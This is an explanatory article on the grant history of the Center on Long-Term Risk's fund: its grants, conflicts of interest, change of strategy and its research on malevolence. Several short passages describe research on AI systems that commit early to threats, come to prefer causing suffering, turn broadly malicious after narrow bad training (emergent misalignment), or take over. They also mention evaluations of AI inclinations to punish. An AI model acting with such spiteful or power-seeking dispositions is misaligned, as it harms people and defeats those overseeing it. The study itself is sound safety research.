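The managers added that they might make no further grants for wild-animal welfare. Eleven months later, they made a larger grant of $47,409 to Animal Ethics, which wanted to bring wild-animal suffering into academia and mainstream animal advocacy. They tentatively believed that careful work on the subject could have a lasting effect on people's moral outlook, and had noticed that several active members of the s-risk community were committed to it. However, they worried that activists might, for instance, call for the wholesale destruction of rainforests. They trusted Animal Ethics to avoid this, but wanted to investigate whether such work was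 "robustly valuable" before giving more.

An earlier grant, made in September 2018, two months before the launch, also touched on the subject. It gave Rethink Priorities $26,000 for two surveys. The more important one, in the managers' view, asked members of the effective altruism movement about population ethics, because people who know each other's values can cooperate more easily. The other asked the general public about reducing wild animal suffering.

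### Paying for people's careers

Five grants paid for degrees, including the three scholarships to former staff discussed below. Rory Svarc received $28,528 to finish a master's in economics without taking a full-time job. Anthony DiGiovanni, a doctoral student in statistics, received $83,343 over three semesters so he would not have to work as a teaching assistant. The first instalment was $36,081, of which about $25,000 was for tuition. DiGiovanni estimated that it would free about 15 hours a week for 15 weeks. This works out at roughly $160 an hour, a high price even for a researcher the managers expected to do important work soon.

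The smallest grants depended most on the applicant's commitment. Timothy Chan got £4,500 ($6,393) to spend four months in Beijing, working alongside people interested in global priorities. An anonymous recipient got $7,200 to think about what to do next. Winston Oswald-Drummond got $7,000 for a college consultant to help him transfer to a better university. The managers argued that someone so committed to CLR's mission might make important contributions later, and would have better prospects with a degree from a top university.

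The table shows rounded totals for the grants on the Center on Long-Term Risk's official list, grouped by the Center's categories. The figures for 2018–2021 include all renewals, even those the fund paid in 2022.

| Purpose | Grants first paid 2018–2021 | Amount | Grants first paid 2022 | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 9 | $605,064 | 5 | $7,000 and £70,720 |
| Degree study | 5 | $421,847 | 1 | $85,144 |
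| Teaching buy-outs | 2 | $108,953 | 1 | £8,000 |
| Career support | 4 | $25,593 | 1 | $4,900 |
| **Total** | **20** | **$1,161,458** | **8** | **$97,044 and £78,720** |

Research received just over half of the money in the first period, but the Michigan grant alone was more than 40% of that. Without it, the fund would have spent more on degrees than on research.

For the eight grants of 2022, the fund published only the recipient, the purpose and the amount:

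- Timothy Chan, a master's degree for people moving into computer science: $85,144;
- Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea, a year of research on short AI timelines (the possibility that transformative AI will arrive soon): £43,000;
- Lukas Holter Melgaard, a summary of infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy's theory of how agents should reason under deep uncertainty: £9,600;
- Nandi Schoots, research on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions: £9,060;
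- Anton L., research on what uncertainty about ethics implies for prioritising s-risks: £9,060;
- Gary O'Brien, a teaching buy-out to study long-term wild animal suffering: £8,000;
- Asher Soryl, research on the ethics of panspermia (spreading life to other planets) and related topics: $7,000;
- Miranda Zhang, living costs while she worked out her career plans: $4,900.

The connection with s-risks is obvious for some of these grants but not for others. For example, research on simplicity in neural networks could help predict what goals an AI will learn, but readers have to guess whether it was funded for that reason. It is also unclear from the grant to O'Brien whether the managers ever carried out the investigation they had promised to do before giving more to Animal Ethics.

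### Conflicts of interest

The fund may not give money to CLR, but it can fund former CLR staff, and its recipients have included Tobias Pulver, Johannes Treutlein and Kaj Sotala. Pulver received $65,397, mostly for living costs during a master's degree in Zurich that would help him move into AI governance. Treutlein received $144,579, the most any one person received, for a master's in computer science at Toronto. Sotala received €45,000 ($50,083) for independent research on the idea that a human mind consists of many interacting agents.

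For the grants to Pulver and Treutlein, the managers disclosed that two of the three had worked with the applicant and that the third also supported the grant. They had considered the conflict of interest and, in both write-ups, said they felt confident enough to go ahead "in this particular case". They also argued that grants within their network were particularly cost-effective to make, and said they were spending time getting to know other potential grantees.

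This argument has some merit, because a manager learns far more about someone from years of working together than from a CV and one reference. But people also tend to overrate their friends and colleagues, and an equally able stranger can't supply the same evidence. The third manager's support was a check, but a weak one, because the two former colleagues could have approved the grant by themselves under the majority rule. The managers did not report any abstentions.

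They thought Sotala's research was only indirectly relevant to s-risks, but considered him a capable researcher who shared their values. Because his work was distinct from CLR's priorities, they thought a grant was more suitable than a job.

These three recipients account for about $260,000, or 22% of the money in the 2018–2021 column. Including Caspar Oesterheld raises the share to 31%. He received $100,000 during his computer science doctorate to free up time for research and let him visit collaborators. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) noted elsewhere that Oesterheld had worked at the Foundational Research Institute, but the managers did not mention this when explaining his grant. All four managers listed for the grant also had ties to CLR. Cooper and Torges were on its staff, and Baumann and Nguyen were on its board.

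Some grantees also went on to work for CLR. CLR hired Kokotajlo in 2020, and DiGiovanni had joined its research team by 2022. In his review of 2023, Clifton announced that Oswald-Drummond had just started as CLR's community manager. Some overlap is unavoidable in a field this small, and the managers had openly described many of their grants as investments in people. But the fund, which was barred from supporting CLR, has still helped train some of CLR's staff.

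### What grantees produced

Kokotajlo's grant may have had the best return for its size. In August 2019 Kokotajlo published *The "Commitment Races" problem*, about agents that have strong reasons to commit as early as possible. In the game of chicken, for example, each driver wants to be the first to throw out the steering wheel, and if both do it before seeing what the other has done, they crash. Advanced AI systems might face the same incentive and commit themselves before they understand what they are committing to. The Center on Long-Term Risk later counted the post among its key publications and began evaluating ways to prevent such races. By 2023, according to Clifton, many researchers in the area considered commitment races a potentially important cause of conflict between AI systems.

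Ahmed's results are harder to credit to his grant. CLR reported that he published two articles on evidential decision theory in the philosophy journal *Mind* in 2020. These appear to be two papers dated 2019. *Objective Value Is Always Newcombizable*, by Ahmed and Spencer, argues that if evidential decision theory is true and options have objective values, it can be irrational to choose an option even when one is certain that it has the most objective value. Ahmed's *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* defends the theory against an argument that its followers can end up poorer than causal decision theorists who had the same opportunities.

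But both articles came out in December 2019, two months after the fund paid him. Academic publishing is slow, so he had almost certainly written them before the grant. A better candidate is Ahmed's *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021), a short book that explains the theory simply and argues that it leads to better decisions. It came out nearly two years after the grant and covers the subject the managers had wanted him to write a book about.

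Much of the other early output was posts on online forums. Sotala extended his series on the mind, and the Wild Animal Initiative published a post on designing interventions for the long term. Stiennon wrote about higher-order game theory, and DiGiovanni criticised an argument that reducing extinction risk has positive expected value. Martin wrote three posts on how AI might take over and how suddenly it might advance. He then worked with Clifton and DiGiovanni on a series about when technical work can reduce conflict between AI systems. CLR listed this series among its key publications, but admitted that it "didn't get much engagement".

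When EAF launched the fund, it said it would experiment with ways of evaluating past grants, such as making predictions about them. Comparing predictions with results would have been especially valuable for grants the managers had disagreed about. No such evaluation seems to have appeared. CLR's annual reviews list grants and some of the resulting publications, and the review of 2021 adds one favourable sentence about the fund's results as a whole. In that review, CLR acknowledged that it had no systematic evaluation of its own research. It had planned to introduce one that year but lacked the staff time.

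## What changed after the 2020 renaming

On 6 March 2020 the Foundational Research Institute became the Center on Long-Term Risk, and EAF stopped using its own name except for its legal entities. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) gave reasons for dropping both names. EAF had chosen its name for its work coordinating effective altruism in German-speaking countries, which it handed over in 2018. After a move to the UK, it was also easy to confuse with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Staff found "Foundational Research Institute" confusing and too grandiose for such a small group. That name also suggested a focus on academic papers, though the group also made grants, ran workshops and gave career advice.

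The team started with more than 600 ideas for the name. They left "suffering" out of it and put the word in the tagline and mission statement instead, because in their experience academics and other outsiders associate it with direct charity or with activism on near-term causes. They thought "risk" would still convey, to some degree, that the group wanted to prevent bad outcomes. In 2018 the team had rejected "S-risk Fund" partly to avoid losing poker players, while this time they worried mainly about academics. As in 2018, a stranger could not guess the fund's purpose from the name they chose.

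### The strategy changed first

Most of the changes behind the new name began before 2020. According to the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), longtermists who worked on s-risks had little to do with those who worked on existential risks until 2018. Existential risks are dangers, such as extinction, that would destroy humanity's long-term potential. EAF asked the people working on existential risks for feedback, and in response decided to do less public moral advocacy and more research, which it considered more pressing anyway. In 2019 it moved its headquarters from Berlin to London because it expected the move to make it easier to hire researchers and work with groups in London and Oxford.

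That year EAF also agreed on two sets of communication guidelines with Nick Beckstead, then a program officer at Open Philanthropy, a large American funder. In his set, Beckstead asked longtermists in general to highlight beliefs and priorities that matter to people focused on s-risks. EAF, in turn, asked those people to write about pessimistic views of the future with more nuance, to consider stressing moral uncertainty and cooperation, and to anticipate misunderstandings. EAF had a safety reason for this, since a reader persuaded that the future will be mostly suffering might decide it would be good to prevent that future by force. EAF wanted anyone its writings persuaded to share its "commitment against violence".

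EAF expected the guidelines to make major funders more interested in s-risks, and it gave a new grant from Open Philanthropy as an example. The grant was $1 million over two years, slightly more than EAF's budget for 2020, and Beckstead was one of its two investigators. Open Philanthropy wrote that it shared the aim of preventing suffering but had "felt ambivalent about EAF's work to date". It thought such speculative, suffering-focused work could be counterproductive unless communicated carefully. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and other grantees in the field to emphasise objectives that different value systems share.

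EAF had been working towards the change of strategy for years, so it would be too strong to say that Open Philanthropy bought it. But EAF was negotiating how to write about its views with someone who was also assessing it for a grant, which is a good reason to consult widely. EAF admitted that it had not sought feedback systematically enough, that some people in its network were unhappy with the result, and that it should have published the guidelines sooner. It planned to reassess their benefits and drawbacks at the end of 2020. CLR postponed this and then, after talking to Open Philanthropy's staff, extended its commitment until at least the end of 2022, although it had not yet done the thorough review.

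### Conflict first, malevolence second

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* made cooperation and conflict involving transformative AI the top priority for 2021, in line with the research agenda. CLR wanted to build a research field around bargaining between AI systems that learn. Such bargaining can fail because the systems start from different beliefs, for instance about how often threats are bluffs, or because they disagree about what counts as a fair deal, the problem that motivated Stiennon's later grant. CLR hoped developers could reduce these risks by coordinating on the relevant features of their systems.

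The second area, malevolence, was new. It came from a forum post whose lead author, David Althaus, had worked on it with CLR's money. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argued that longtermists should try to keep cruel and ruthless people out of power. By malevolence they meant strongly elevated levels of at least some of the "Dark Tetrad" traits:

- Machiavellianism: manipulating others for one's own ends, with indifference to morality;
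- narcissism: an inflated sense of one's importance and a craving for admiration;
- psychopathy: callousness and impulsiveness, without empathy or guilt;
- sadism: taking pleasure in other people's pain.

These traits tend to occur together, and some of them may help people gain power. Hitler, Mao and Stalin are the main examples. Althaus and Baumann thought that leaders like these make great-power war, extremism and permanent totalitarian rule more likely, although they called the evidence for such links fairly weak.

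Advanced technology would increase the potential harm. A reckless leader of an AI project might ignore warning signs. Malevolent people are probably more willing to make threats and less interested in compromise, so their conflicts would escalate more often. This connects malevolence with CLR's first priority. In the worst case, a dictator with an obedient AI and a digital copy of their own mind could rule forever, with nobody left to restrain any sadism.

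### Could anyone screen for it?

The most important remedy in the post is a test for malevolence that people can't cheat. Current tests are mostly questionnaires and interviews, and a clever psychopath can lie in both. Official diagnoses don't help much either, because the most dangerous people control their impulses, stay out of prison and never see a therapist. Althaus and Baumann suggested asking former colleagues, or checking whether a person's brain shows signs of pleasure when they see others in pain. Governments and companies could then screen candidates for their most powerful positions, as they already do for security clearances.

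Any such test will make mistakes, and when malevolence is rare, false positives can outnumber correct ones. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 candidates are highly malevolent, and that a test catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of everyone else. It flags 90 highly malevolent people and 495 others, so about 85% of those flagged are not highly malevolent. If 10% of the candidates are highly malevolent, that share falls to a third. Screening therefore makes more sense for posts that attract such people than for the general population, and even there a positive result should probably lead to further investigation before anyone loses a job. Governments might also use the tests to brand opponents as psychopaths.

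The most controversial proposals concern genetics. Genes account for roughly 30–50% of the variation in adult personality, while the environment that siblings share accounts for only about 5–25%. If parents ever select embryos for other traits, Althaus and Baumann wanted them to also avoid embryos with extreme genetic scores for dark traits, such as those above the 99th percentile. They did not advocate genetic enhancement and thought it would be premature to campaign publicly for such selection. A regime could misuse it, for example by calling independence antisocial and breeding it out.

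A more basic objection is that ideology and political institutions explain atrocities better than personality does. Althaus and Baumann conceded that extremist ideologies have plausibly mattered much more. They answered that tens of millions of people already work against those ideologies or for stable government, and that personality still makes a difference. Khrushchev and Gorbachev, for example, broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did far less harm. Such comparisons are shaky, since historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who caused disasters. The argument that personality is neglected is better, but it only shows that more research is worthwhile, and a problem can be neglected because nobody knows how to solve it.

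It may also have led them to pass over some practical options. In the forum discussion of *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, a commenter who worked on improving British government institutions thought the post was too quick to dismiss political remedies as crowded. Many groups promote democracy, but few work on the rules that would stop a malevolent leader, such as limits on emergency powers or elections for parties instead of individuals. The reply conceded that the post said little about politics because its authors knew little about it.

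Four years later, another forum post, *Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence to tackle x- and s-risks*, proposed trying tests on effective altruist organisations first and using small improvements to win early adopters. In its careers advice, 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* still describes very little work being done on the topic.

### From dictators to AI systems

Althaus and Baumann also pointed out that psychopathy and sadism presumably evolved because they were sometimes useful. If similar traits are useful to an AI system during training, the system may acquire them too. CLR built on this idea and began to investigate how an AI might come to *prefer* creating suffering. Such an AI would pose a different danger from one that causes suffering as a side effect or carries out a threat to get something, because it would have no reason to stop once it had achieved its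 other goals.

One possible origin is training on games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. If the payoffs always add up to a constant, $u_1 + u_2 = c$, then

$$u_1 = c - u_2,$$

and whatever maximises the first player's payoff also minimises the second's. The training reward can't distinguish an AI that wants to do well from one that wants its opponent to do badly. Outside such games the difference matters a great deal, because the second AI would turn down a deal that benefits both sides. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), staff have studied whether training on these games does produce spitefulness, but they have not yet published the results.

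### A priority without grants

None of the 28 grants first paid between 2018 and 2022 was explicitly for work on malevolence, either in people or in AI. However, the 2022 entries are only a line long, and scholarship holders may have worked on the topic without this appearing in the list.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had made malevolence a priority for its own research but was still unsure how it compared with its other work. It planned to learn more about the relevant science and policy before deciding what kinds of grants to recommend, and said only that it "might" make some targeted grants to experts. According to CLR's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*, a key staff member in the area was ill for most of 2021, and the research made less progress than CLR had hoped. Malevolence was not among the main topics CLR named for 2022, though Clifton's team still planned to study how AI systems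 might acquire preferences that lead to conflict.

The need for groundwork can't be the whole explanation, because CLR said that bargaining between AI systems needed groundwork too, yet in 2021 the fund paid for the Michigan project and for Stiennon's and Martin's research on related questions. The illness probably mattered more. There were also game theorists and machine learning researchers who needed little persuasion to work on bargaining, whereas a psychologist would first have had to become interested in a long-term risk that hardly anyone had written about.

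### Looking for grants instead of waiting for them

In its review of 2020, CLR said it had found open application rounds "not to be very valuable so far". It planned to focus on proactive grants, studying a field first and then approaching people who could do the work. Staff completed three short investigations that year, into moral circle expansion, malevolence, and technical research on bargaining in machine learning. They were pursuing grant opportunities only in the last area.

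In 2020, CLR ran its first summer research fellowship, which gave it another way to meet promising people. It received 67 applications, made eleven offers, and credited the fellowship with at least four hires and two grants. A three-month fellowship lets a grantmaker see how someone works, which an application form can't do. But the fellowship mostly reaches people already willing to spend a summer on CLR's questions.

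Much larger grants came from the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), a new Swiss non-profit whose mission was to improve the quality of life of future generations. CLR staff advised it on grants, while the CLR Fund continued separately. In 2021 CERR committed $15 million to establish the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI, and $3 million to Carnegie Mellon University for a laboratory under the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. CERR made both commitments partly on CLR's recommendation. Together they were more than fifteen times the total of all the grants the fund first paid from 2018 to 2021.

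Both were close to CLR's research. Conitzer had developed the theory of safe Pareto improvements with Oesterheld, and when the fund supported Oesterheld's doctorate, its managers expected him to move to the new laboratory. Three CLR staff members formed a transition team to set up the Cooperative AI Foundation, and a former CLR summer fellow joined them. Early on, the foundation named Ruairi Donnelly, the chair of CLR's board, and Dario Amodei among its prospective trustees. Amodei led Anthropic, an AI company in which CERR had invested, again partly on CLR's recommendation.

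In its review of 2021, the Center on Long-Term Risk was "ambivalent" about its advising. It was satisfied with the size and rigour of its recommendations, but it had failed to make progress on systematic studies of causes and interventions. Staff had usually looked into opportunities they heard about through their network. The proactive method was meant to improve on open rounds by surveying a field before choosing whom to support, so it had produced much bigger grants without the intended surveys.

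CERR also funded much of CLR's own work, with around $1.24 million in grants. CLR said it might have serious difficulty continuing at its current level without this support. An adviser in that position has some reason not to tell its client that a favoured grant is a bad idea. There is no evidence that this happened, but outsiders would have had a way to check if CLR had finished its systematic studies. CERR became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, when it had about $200 million in assets, according to the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. It is now called Macroscopic Ventures.

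The fund's role shrank because CERR was making the large grants. In its plans for 2022, CLR placed the fund under community-building and expected it to make grants "mostly to support individuals in our community". All eight grants first paid that year went to individuals.

### The fund since 2022

At the end of 2022, the Center on Long-Term Risk had a funding shortfall. It cut its planned 2023 budget by 30%, and staff took voluntary pay cuts. The fund, whose money was separate, continued making grants on a small scale. Between January 2023 and March 2026, it made the first payments on another 18 grants, all to individuals.

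| Year of first payment | Grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | $62,788 and £29,000 |
| 2024 | 10 | $63,911, £81,735 and €2,500 |
| 2025 | 1 | $1,300 |
| 2026, to the end of March | 2 | $5,000 and £1,200 |

This comes to roughly $280,000 (at about $1.27 to the pound), not much more than the Michigan grant alone. About two thirds of it paid for six people's university studies. The largest grant, £39,180, covered Sylvester Kollin's fees and living costs for a master's in the philosophy of science.

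Much of the rest went to subjects from the 2019 call. Nathaniel Sauerberg received $15,277 to research safe Pareto improvements that rely on cryptographic commitments instead of teaching, and Sung En Chiang received £2,000 to study cheating in such schemes. Samuel Martin received another £26,000 to link current multi-agent research to s-risk scenarios. The grant most closely related to malevolence was £9,000 in 2024 for Timothy Chan's part in a project on "model punitive evals", which presumably test how inclined AI models are to punish.

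Two of the 2024 grants, £3,200 to Niels Warncke and $3,000 to Dylan Xu, paid for projects with CLR staff before the recipients joined CLR as fellows. Warncke now leads CLR's empirical research. These grants come very close to breaking the fund's rule against supporting CLR's own projects. They are small, but the list includes no explanation of why they were acceptable.

In *Research*, an overview of its current work, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) describes its August 2020 list of priority areas as outdated but still partly relevant. One of its two main agendas is safe Pareto improvements, for which it is drafting policies to propose to AI companies. The other is the personas, or characters, that language models adopt. Researchers, including some at CLR, found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it malicious in general, an effect they call emergent misalignment.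 CLR considers malicious personas especially worrying for s-risks, so something like its earlier malevolence priority has returned, now focused on AI systems that researchers can experiment on.

The fund has hardly taken part in this. Its only grant of 2025 was $1,300 to Anders Cairns Woodruff for research on emergent misalignment. CLR scaled back its community-building that year because staff had left, which may explain why the fund made no other grants. In early 2026 the fund gave Matt Hampton $5,000 to model the conditions for specific harmful scenarios and Tim Parker £1,200 to study acausal interactions, which was also the subject of its 2018 grant to Kokotajlo.
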